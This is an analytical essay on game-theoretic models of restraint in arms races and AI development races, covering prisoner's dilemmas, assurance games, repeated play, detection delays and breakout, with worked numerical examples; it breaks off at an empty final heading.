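# Repeated public commitments and common knowledge as supports for restraint in arms races and AI races

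## What a race is, and when holding back can pay

In arms control and AI policy, a race is a contest in which each competitor gains by being ahead, but the faster any of them moves, the greater the danger to all. States have raced to build warships and nuclear weapons. Companies and states are now racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most or all of the mental work people do, and then superintelligence, which would do that work far better. A competitor shows restraint when it develops or arms more slowly than it could, or stops, even though this weakens its position, and it races when it advances at full speed regardless of the shared risk. When no authority can compel the competitors to hold back, each one's restraint has to depend on what it expects the others to do. One proposal is that a competitor build this expectation by saying publicly and repeatedly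 that it will hold back if the others do.

The heads of two leading AI companies described the difficulty in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told a panel that "a slightly slower pace" might be good for society and would require some coordination. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline to his own. When the moderator remarked that Amodei could just slow down, he answered that he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them was very hard to get. In a separate interview, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he said (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

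The newsletter Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from the same executives' remarks but are less sure that they describe a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, a firm keeps developing regardless of its rival when the risk is low, but when the risk is high it wants to stop if and only if the rival stops too. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worthless by itself because the promiser gains by breaking it whatever the rival does, but if each side wants to stop when the other stops, a believable promise may be all that is missing.

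Taken at face value, Hassabis's answer fits the more hopeful case. But a competitor who planned to keep racing would have good reason to give the same answer, because rivals who stop are easier to beat. Determining which case applies requires looking at the payoffs.

### Three games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In game theory, a competitor is self-interested if it ranks outcomes by its own gains and losses. A self-interested competitor can still fear catastrophe, since a company's owners would die in a human extinction along with everyone else. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player would gain by changing only its own strategy, though the outcome may be good for none of them.

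With two players who can each hold back or race, four payoffs describe the whole situation. R is what each gets when both hold back, and P what each gets when both race. T is the payoff from racing against a rival who holds back, and S the payoff from holding back against a rival who races. (The letters stand for reward, punishment, temptation and sucker's payoff.)

In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. An August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives an example from nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a side's payoff by 1, and a side that builds alone can take 2 from the other. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

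| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Race | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A player scores one point more by racing than by holding back, whatever the rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to race, which leaves both worse off than if neither had built anything. Even a player certain that the rival would hold back would race. Over many rounds, the threat of retaliation can change this, but there is no such threat in a single round.

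An assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, has the order R > T > P > S. Each side now prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and think that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China is one. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0. (They print the 2 and the 0 in the opposite order, which does not fit their own description of the game.)

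| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both players like mutual restraint better, but a player who expects the other to race should race too. How confident does a player have to be? Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint then pays qR + (1 − q)S on average and racing pays qT + (1 − q)P, so restraint is at least as good when

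q ≥ (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

Here the required confidence that the rival will hold back is 1/9. A player who thinks the rival is only 12% likely to hold back should still hold back, because mutual restraint is worth so much more than any other outcome. With less lopsided payoffs, the required confidence can be close to certainty.

In Deadlock, a third game that gets less attention, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so neither has a reason to agree to restraint. A single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this form, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6.

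| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Race | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The experimenters then add a risk of losing everything, which grows with unsafe play. Once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, two players who always develop safely earn more over the whole race than two who never do, although unsafe play remains tempting in every round. The order of the payoffs, and therefore the type of game, depends on the size of the risk.

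### One round of the AI race

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works this out with a simple model of a race to superintelligence between two sides. If neither side builds, both get 0. If the winner keeps control of its system, the winner gets W and the loser gets −W. The winner loses control with probability p, in which case both sides suffer a disaster worth −D. A side that races alone is certain to win, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. The first system to arrive settles the outcome, so only the winner's system can cause the disaster.

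The four payoffs follow directly. The numerical columns use W = 1 and D = 9, which makes a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Payoff | Formula | p = 5% | p = 12% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T, race alone | (1 − p)W − pD | 0.50 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| P, both race | −pD | −0.45 | −1.08 | −1.80 |
| S, rival races alone | −(1 − p)W − pD | −1.40 | −1.96 | −2.60 |

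P is always above S, so a side that expects its rival to race will race. P is also below R whenever there is any risk at all. What changes with the risk is the comparison of T with R. Racing against a restrained rival pays as long as (1 − p)W is greater than pD, and at those risks the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes an assurance game when

p > W / (W + D).

The threshold is 10% when D = 9W, 1% when D = 99W, and 50% when disaster is only as bad as winning is good (D = W).

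Crossing the line makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. It does not make restraint wise, because mutual racing is still an equilibrium as well. The confidence a player needs comes from the same payoffs. Racing improves a player's position by (1 − p)W whatever the rival does: against a restrained rival it turns a standstill into a win, and against a racing one it turns a certain loss into an even chance. Its cost is the risk of disaster, pD, but that cost counts only if the rival would otherwise have held back, since a rival who races anyway brings the same risk down on both. So restraint pays when

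q ≥ (1 − p)W / (pD).

For W = 1 and D = 9, a player who puts the risk at 12% needs to be about 81% confident that the rival will hold back. The required confidence falls to 44% if the player puts the risk at 20%, and to 11% at 50%.

These numbers somewhat weaken the post's conclusion. It cites Amodei and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, as having put the risk at 10% or more, and infers that cooperation is possible given the companies' own view of the risk. But at exactly 10%, with D = 9W, the required confidence is 100%. Slightly above 10%, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but the slightest doubt can upset it. The post concedes that "the hard part is verification and assurance", and the confidence formula shows how hard this gets when the perceived risk is modest.

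As the post correctly says in reply to critics who worry about losing, how bad losing would be does not affect where the dilemma ends, because neither T nor R includes it. Under the formula, however, it does affect the confidence that restraint requires. If losing is four times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence rises from 44% to 67% at a risk of 20%, and from 81% to 92% at a risk of 12%. If losing is mild enough, Deadlock can appear. For example, when losing is half as bad as winning is good, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint at any risk below about 2.7%.

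Nobody can measure D/W, and readers of the post disputed its value. One commented that a leader might value winning at least as much as he feared extinction, since superintelligence could let him live for a very long time instead of dying of old age. A leader with those values would still be in the dilemma at risks of 50% or more.

### Older models, and what they left out

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that cannot avoid AGI and can only choose whether to pursue it at a baseline or an accelerated speed. The baseline speed leaves resources for reducing risk, so it comes close to pacing, or advancing no faster than safety work does. Accelerating takes those resources away. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller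 benefit B. If both choose the same speed, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the cost, and an assurance game (the report calls it a coordination game) if the cost is larger. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so a shared cost of 1 produces a dilemma and a shared cost of 3 produces an assurance game. If the cost stays at 3 but the first-mover's prize A rises from 10 to 18, the gain becomes 4 and the game is a dilemma again. A large first-mover advantage can thus produce a dilemma, but this is only one of the report's two cases, and its title leaves out the other. The required confidence has the same form as in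 the post: the gain from racing divided by the shared cost, or two thirds when the gain is 2 and the cost is 3.

RAND's model has something the post lacks, namely money earned along the way. Suppose that AGI may or may not arrive in a given round, and that until it does each country collects a return on its existing AI. Let n be the chance that a round passes without AGI, C the return when both stay at baseline, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If the countries fix their speeds at the outset, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

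[(1 − n)/n] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With the gain at 2, the cost at 3 and n at 90%, the left side is about −0.11. Restraint then fails if accelerating alone brings in even 0.12 more per round than joint restraint does. When AGI still seems some way off, ordinary revenue can outweigh a catastrophe that would be decisive if AGI seemed close. For companies, which depend on that revenue, this result is less encouraging than the one-round threshold.

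*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report that became a journal article in 2016, began this literature with a model that has no such switch between games. In it, n teams (not the n used earlier) each choose a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the top score wins, and it avoids disaster with probability equal to its own s. Capability varies at random between 0 and µ, so when µ is low, cutting corners matters more than skill. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams.

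If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut ε in safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives an equilibrium safety level of µ/(en), or full safety when that exceeds 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at s = 0.5, which is a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams settle at s = 0.2, which is an 80% chance. If enmity is halved, two teams take every precaution. More information makes disaster more likely in this model. When two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a close follower has to cut safety to stay ahead. The harm comes from knowing who is ahead, and the model leaves out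 a different kind of knowledge, which is what a rival intends to do.

Its other limit is the scale of payoffs. With e between 0 and 1, losing to a rival ranges from as bad as a disaster to as good as a safe win, so D can never outweigh the prize many times over. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit and lets one state be ahead of the other. It sets the chance of disaster at 15% if the winner has raced. For equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and little technical uncertainty, its formulas make mutual restraint an equilibrium once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, mutual restraint is the only equilibrium, because a state would then rather hold back even against a racing rival. If one state has a lead that would win it an even contest 88% of the time, it holds back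 even against a racing rival once the harm passes about 1.4 times the value of a safe win, while the laggard keeps racing against a restrained leader until the harm reaches about 3.6 times. Between those figures, the leader sincerely prefers to hold back, and the laggard exploits this by racing.

### The case for calling it a dilemma

Many people who work on the subject still start from the prisoner's dilemma. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, June 2026) begins with a one-round dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. There are serious arguments for this starting point. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any agreement would be extremely unstable because breakout, a dash to a lead so large that later retaliation no longer matters, would be too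 easy. The writer Hunter Ash added in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is no model for AI, because a country can own warheads without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. Ash also argued that the side that held back would have nothing to fire in return. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes both writers at length before disagreeing with them.

Low perceived risk is the simplest of the reasons. A leader who puts p at 2% and D at nine times W is in a dilemma, and arguments about game structure won't change that. One such leader is enough to make both sides race. If one side puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, the confident side races whatever the other does, and the worried side, if it understands this, races too. Roussel and colleagues answer that perceptions are shifting in favor of restraint. They cite the 2023 statement on extinction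 risk signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year. These are some evidence that the signatories don't consider p negligible, but very little evidence of how they judge D/W, and a government gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration.

The assumptions that make the prize decisive raise D as well as W, so a bigger prize does not automatically push the race back into a dilemma. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any rival's military. A rival would then have good reason to attack the project before completion, and a system able to overpower a superpower's military would be ruinous for its makers if they lost control of it. Whoever commanded it could also overturn the government at home. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026) similarly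 argues that going fast is not clearly in the racer's own interest.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example that counts against their own position. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build, which it regards as just as bad. The United States therefore builds, because it is only 80% confident that China will hold back and would need to be 90% confident to do the same. Restraint can thus fail even between rivals who trust each other quite a lot, if losing the race seems about as bad as losing control.

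The argument I find hardest to dismiss, a reader may feel, concerns numbers of firms.

Suppose that five firms compete for a prize worth 1, that losers get nothing, that each firm loses 9 in a disaster, and that each firm in the race adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster. If all five race, each can expect about 0.19 from the prize and −0.45 from the risk, for a total of −0.26. A firm that drops out while the other four continue gets −0.36. A firm that races while the other four hold back gets 0.90. Racing is better for the firm in both cases, because it weighs only the risk it adds, but all five would do better if they all stopped and got 0. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result in a fuller model. When the number of firms is above a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value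 for them.

The example assumes that a lone racer creates only a 1% risk, but that depends on how the danger arises. If the danger comes from the most advanced system, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, a firm that pressed on alone would create the whole risk, and the one-round threshold would apply again. The small-increment argument therefore fits a laggard in a crowded field much better than it fits the leading firm. Even so, having more rivals makes assurance harder. If four rivals each hold back with a probability of 90%, independently of one another, all four hold back only 66% of the time.

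*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the pessimistic view furthest. In its model, the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a firm deploys or delays, because the catastrophe strikes everyone no matter who causes it, and firms race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. The same cancellation occurs in the one-round game. Against a rival who is certain to race, the advantage of racing is (1 − p)W, which does not depend on D. D matters only if there is some chance that the rival will hold back, and it matters more as that chance grows. Whether fear of disaster affects a player's choice therefore depends partly on what that player believes the rival will do.

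Katzke and Futerman distinguish verification, which raises each side's confidence that the other will hold back without changing the payoffs, from commitment devices, which change the payoffs by penalizing a breach. They count a public statement as a weak commitment device, since a player who breaks its word loses credibility, and they doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. In an assurance game, a commitment may not have to outweigh that threat, as long as it raises confidence past the threshold for holding back. Each side's confidence in its rival depends partly on what the rival believes about it.

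A statement announces an intention, and a competitor loses nothing by making it. A signal is an action that a competitor would lose more by taking if it planned to race than if it planned to hold back. A binding commitment goes further, because a competitor that breaks it faces a penalty it cannot avoid.

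## Repeated play: how future retaliation supports restraint

Rivals who will meet again can punish each other for racing. If one races now, the others can race later, so a competitor who cares enough about the future may hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma. Economists developed much of this theory to explain how companies keep prices high without an explicit agreement, which antitrust law usually forbids. A company that undercuts its rivals wins customers at once but loses profits in the price war that follows.

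In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play the one-round game repeatedly, and each sees the other's previous moves before choosing its next one. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to payoffs in the next round relative to payoffs in this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round counts as 9 now, and the same payoff two rounds away counts as 8.1.

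A player using the strategy called grim trigger holds back until someone races, and then races forever. Suppose both players use it. Holding back earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Racing earns T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.50. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 would get a total of 30 from holding back and 14 from racing, so the player holds back. At 0.4 the totals are 5 and about 5.7, so the player races. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival who will race forever. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) uses this kind of threat to show that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the one-round game. In an assurance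 game, T is below R, so the threshold is negative and mutual restraint needs no threat. In Deadlock, players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so a return to racing doesn't punish them and the threshold is above 1.

Tit-for-tat is more forgiving. A player using it holds back in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. A rival who races once and then returns to restraint gets T and then S, instead of R twice. Restraint therefore also requires δ to be at least (T − R)/(R − S). With S = 0, this minimum is 0.67, so the milder punishment works only on more patient players.

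The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous around 1980 by running two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both of which it won. Critics, including the economist Ken Binmore, later objected that its success depended on which other programs people happened to enter. Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly, because two players using it can keep punishing each other in turn after a single accidental breach.

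### Many equilibria

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a general version of a result that game theorists had long taken for granted. For two players, the result is that almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if both are patient enough and each gets more on average than the worst the other could force on it. In the example, a player can always secure 1 by racing, so any feasible pattern that gives both players an average of more than 1 can be an equilibrium. They can both hold back forever. They can take turns racing, for an average of 2.5 each. One can also race in every third round while the other always holds back, which gives the first an average of about 3.7 and the second 2.

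Mutual racing in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because a player who expects the rival to race no matter what can do no better than race. Repetition therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, concede that theory can list the possible equilibria of an industry but cannot predict which one will emerge. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare acknowledge that analysts sometimes just assume that players will coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium if one exists, but for rivals who distrust each other, achieving that coordination is much of the problem.

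To see how much trust the players would need, suppose each chooses at the outset between grim trigger and racing forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total payoffs are as follows, with the row player's listed first.

| | Rival uses grim trigger | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| Always race | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

This is an assurance game. Grim trigger is the better choice if the player thinks there is at least a 1 in 17 chance (about 6%) that the rival is using it too. The required probability rises to 50% at a discount factor of 0.6, and to 100% at 0.5. Patience in the repeated dilemma, like a high risk of disaster in the one-round AI race, thus makes restraint depend on what each side expects of the other.

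### When a breach takes time to notice

So far, the rival has noticed a breach at once and retaliated in the next round. Now suppose that a player can race for k rounds before the rival responds, so that k = 1 means immediate detection. The racer gets T for k rounds and P after that, for a total of

[(1 − δ^k)T + δ^k P] / (1 − δ).

Holding back still earns R/(1 − δ), so it is at least as good when

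δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the same payoffs, the discount factor has to be at least 0.50 with immediate detection, 0.79 with a three-round delay, and 0.94 with a twelve-round delay.

Players who are patient enough can still cooperate when they see each other's moves late. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, proved this for any delay with a known upper limit. Their players treat the rounds as several separate games. With a three-round delay, for example, rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on form one game, rounds 2, 5, 8 and so on form another, and the remaining rounds form a third. Before each move in one of these games, a player has seen the previous move in that game. Each game then works as if there were no delay, except that its moves are three rounds apart, so its discount factor is δ³ instead of δ.

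Patience is harder to come by when the game itself may end. Suppose that each round has a 20% chance of being the last, whatever the players do. A player with a discount factor of 0.95 then has an effective factor of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. With immediate detection, this is comfortably above 0.50 and restraint holds. With a three-round delay, 0.76³ is only about 0.44, and restraint fails. Without the risk of an early end, the same player would have held back even with a delay of 13 rounds. (If racing makes a disastrous end more likely, that risk is itself a reason to hold back, and the calculation changes.)

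Restraint is also harder to sustain when contests are large and infrequent. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the US government's practice of buying vaccines in bulk to break up collusion between suppliers. Each auction is then worth more to a supplier who undercuts the others, and the next chance to retaliate is further off. An AI race that depended on a few enormous training runs would have the same two features. Faster detection supports restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models AI development, suggests that an outside evaluator working inside a company, such as the research group METR, could reveal a breach before the company released anything, and so make pacing easier to sustain.

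### What breaks the argument

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length, the only equilibrium is to race every time. If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither can later punish a breach in that round, so both race. Nothing they do in round 99 can then change what happens in round 100, so they race in round 99 too, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. Fudenberg and Maskin give this as the classic case in which a long but finite game has far fewer equilibria than an endless one.

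An uncertain end prevents unravelling only if another round always remains likely enough. If both players know that after a certain date the chance of another round will be too low to support any cooperation, they will race from that date on, and the unravelling starts there. Competitors who all expect AGI by about the same year could be in this position, even if none of them knows the month. Restraint is less fragile in an assurance game, because mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in the last round. In a prisoner's dilemma, a little doubt about the rival's motives can also sustain restraint for a while, since each player then has a reputation to protect.

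Breakout is a more serious objection for AI. In the example with the 20% risk, the players could not affect when the game ended. In a breakout, a player races precisely in order to end the contest on its own terms. Let b be the chance that racing against a restrained rival produces a decisive lead before the rival can respond, and suppose that the leader then gets T in every round. Restraint requires

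δ(1 − b) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs used here, no amount of patience can sustain restraint once b is above 50%. These payoffs value dominance at a modest 5 per round. If it were worth 21, restraint would fail whenever b was above 10%. More patience would not prevent this, because a more patient player also puts more weight on lasting dominance. Ivaldi and colleagues find a similar effect in markets where a drastic innovation can drive a rival out, and conclude that collusion is less of a concern in innovative industries. The same effect makes it harder for AI companies to sustain mutual restraint.

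Abraham and colleagues apply grim trigger to their AGI race, which ends when one country gets AGI. A simplified example leaves out revenue earned along the way and uses the version of their game that is a dilemma in a single round, with a gain of 2 from accelerating alone and a shared cost of 1. A country that breaks the agreement gets the gain only if AGI arrives before the other country reacts, but it is certain to bear the shared cost because the breach leads both to accelerate. Restraint therefore holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below 50%. If the other country takes three rounds to respond, the limit falls to about 21%. When Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that breakout would be too easy, he is in these terms claiming that AGI could arrive before rivals could detect a breach and respond.

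That claim may become more plausible the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing while two countries pause. If one of them then secretly resumes, the other has less time to act than it would have had earlier in the pause, even if the gap between them is the same when the breach begins. Cheaper monitoring and quicker responses can offset this for a time.

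More players make restraint harder still. In the basic model used by Ivaldi and colleagues, equal firms share a market, and any firm that undercuts the others takes all of it for one round. For restraint to hold, the discount factor must be at least 0.50 with two firms, 0.67 with three and 0.80 with five, because as the number of firms grows, each has less to lose from a price war and more to gain by starting one. Unequal shares also make restraint harder. A firm with a tenth of the market would need a discount factor of 0.90, which suggests that a laggard is often the most likely to defect. A firm with much lower costs than its rivals may also be hard to restrain, since it can survive a price war better than they can.

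When only two players have an agreement, retaliation falls on the one who broke it. If there are five players and one discovers that another has broken the agreement, a general return to racing also punishes the other three. Players could try to design a more selective punishment, but those who carry it out may then need a reward for doing so. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem requires an extra condition for games with more than two players, to make such rewards possible.

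### Retaliating on poor information

In many contests, rivals cannot see each other's actions directly. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) study a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that a member has overproduced, or only that demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume restraint.

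In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and all of them know this. When the price falls, they know that weak demand is the cause, but they punish one another anyway. If they stopped, each would have a reason to overproduce the next time, and the restraint would collapse. In one of Green and Porter's examples, a ten-week episode of punishment occurs about once a year. They note that the numbers behind this example are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

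The same logic applies to an arms or AI race. In an example with the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.95, a breach always sets off an alarm, but each round of mutual restraint also has a 10% chance of a false alarm. After every alarm, both sides race for a set number of rounds and then return to restraint.

| Rounds of racing after an alarm | Does restraint hold? | Average payoff, with later rounds discounted |
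|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 2.69 |
| 10 | Yes | 2.13 |
| Forever | Yes | 1.69 |

A single round of punishment is too short to deter racing, so restraint collapses. Grim trigger, which punishes a breach forever, deters cheating, but the first false alarm, which comes after ten rounds on average, ends restraint permanently. Two rounds of punishment are just enough to deter a breach and preserve most of the benefit of restraint. In practice, rivals would have to find this length without knowing each other's payoffs or how often their alarms were false.

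Would it help to check on each other more often? Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Informational Requirements for Cooperation*, show that this depends on how much the players learn from each check. They prove that, for any equilibrium,

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs].

Detectability measures how much a player's deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. In the paper's example, each player's move produces a signal that is correct with some fixed probability. By this measure, a signal that is correct 90% of the time is about 43 times as informative as one that is correct 60% of the time. Shorter rounds bring δ closer to 1, but each round then usually reveals less, and the two effects can cancel out. Two AI companies that reviewed each other's public announcements daily instead of monthly might learn almost nothing more about secret training runs.

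Rivals also have to agree on which signals to watch and what counts as a breach. In Green and Porter's model, firms must all watch the same price to know when a punishment has begun or ended, and Green and Porter think it natural to assume that such a complex arrangement starts with an explicit agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a Christmas promotion would break a tacit understanding not to cut prices. AI companies that had promised to hold back would similarly have to ask whether a more efficient training method, or a new data center built to serve existing customers, broke that promise.

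## Models in which rivals set their speed under a shared risk of disaster

In the repeated games above, every round starts from the same position, so racing in one round neither puts a firm ahead in the next nor makes the next more dangerous. But AI companies keep the capability they have built, and how dangerous it is depends partly on how far safety work has come. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh include both facts in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, two months after *Racing to Ruin*. They ask when two profit-maximizing firms would slow AI research to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

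Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The risk depends only on the more capable firm. There is no risk while that firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, disaster arrives at a rate, called the disaster hazard, that stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A constant hazard of 0.9 would mean a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time.

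Until disaster strikes, firm i's profit at each moment is exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Firms discount future profit at rate r, so a higher r means less patience. Disaster ends both firms' profits but does them no other harm, so firms in the model have less reason to avoid it than an executive who expects to die in it.

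Pacing has an exact meaning here: the firms advance at speed g, right along the threshold, and run no risk. If both do this from a level start, their profits grow at rate g(α − β). If both race, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but the distance above safety grows too. To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make joint racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is worth under the actual, changing hazard. Per unit of initial profit, with V for the value of each course,

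V(pace) = 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

effective hazard = 1 / V(race) − (r − α + β).

Their main example has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½. The hazard is zero at the threshold and rises steadily as the firms move away from it. In a race it passes 0.9 after about 0.28 units of time, but because the firms discount later danger, it does the same damage overall as a constant hazard of 0.9. Joint racing is then worth 0.3448 and joint pacing 0.4.

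### Three levels of risk

The paper's first theorem divides the possibilities by two cutoffs. It covers strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the current threshold, and that are best replies from every position.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; no equilibrium has level firms pacing forever |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
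| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing; racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, they prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing, which makes the game a Deadlock. A firm that races also gets at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, the racer's profit rises and the danger stays the same, because the racer sets the frontier either way. No promise could therefore hold a firm to an outcome worth less to it than joint racing.

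The upper cutoff applies to a firm that is ahead of a rival who will race no matter what. If the leader slows to g, it gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth, but both firms are safe until the rival catches up. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. Each firm loses less when both slow, because its rival's progress then does less harm to its profits. This saving, (1 − g)β, is the gap between the two cutoffs. So the more AI companies take business from one another, the wider the range of risks at which they would slow together but not alone. With β at 1.8 instead of 1, the range in the example would run from 0.1 to 1.

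The middle region looks like an assurance game but has an underlying prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each firm had to fix its speed forever at the outset, and the hazard above the threshold were a constant 0.9. The model's profit formula then gives these values, with the row firm's listed first.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| Race | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

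Racing is better in both columns. Pacing is an equilibrium in the full model because each firm can see the other's speed and change its own.

### Why a leader might wait

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races at full speed, while the leader holds to the threshold until the follower catches up. After that they pace together.

In the example, the leader is on the threshold and 0.1 ahead, so the follower needs 0.2 units of time to catch up. If the leader races immediately and never stops, its payoff is 0.3448. If it slows down and the follower draws level and keeps racing, the leader has to race again and gets 0.3396, because it gave up its lead for only a short period of safety. If the follower instead starts pacing once it is level, the leader gets about 0.370 by the paper's formulas. The leader should therefore slow down only if the follower will pace after catching up. But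 the follower behaves the same way in both cases until then, so the leader cannot tell from its conduct which to expect. If anything can help the leader tell, it is a believable statement of what the follower will do next.

The follower has its own reason to hurry, because the leader finds waiting less attractive when the follower approaches more slowly. The leader will also wait only for a limited time. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the same formulas imply that it holds back only if the follower is less than about 0.29 behind.

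Starting late is a bigger obstacle. Two level firms that have already passed the threshold must pause until safety catches up, and they remain exposed to the hazard while they wait. With the same constant hazard, pausing is worthwhile only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold, a distance that two racing firms cover in 0.12 units of time. If they are further above it, both prefer to keep racing, and they are back in Deadlock. The window is this narrow because of the example's numbers, but some window exists whenever pacing beats racing at the threshold.

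### Safety progress and patience

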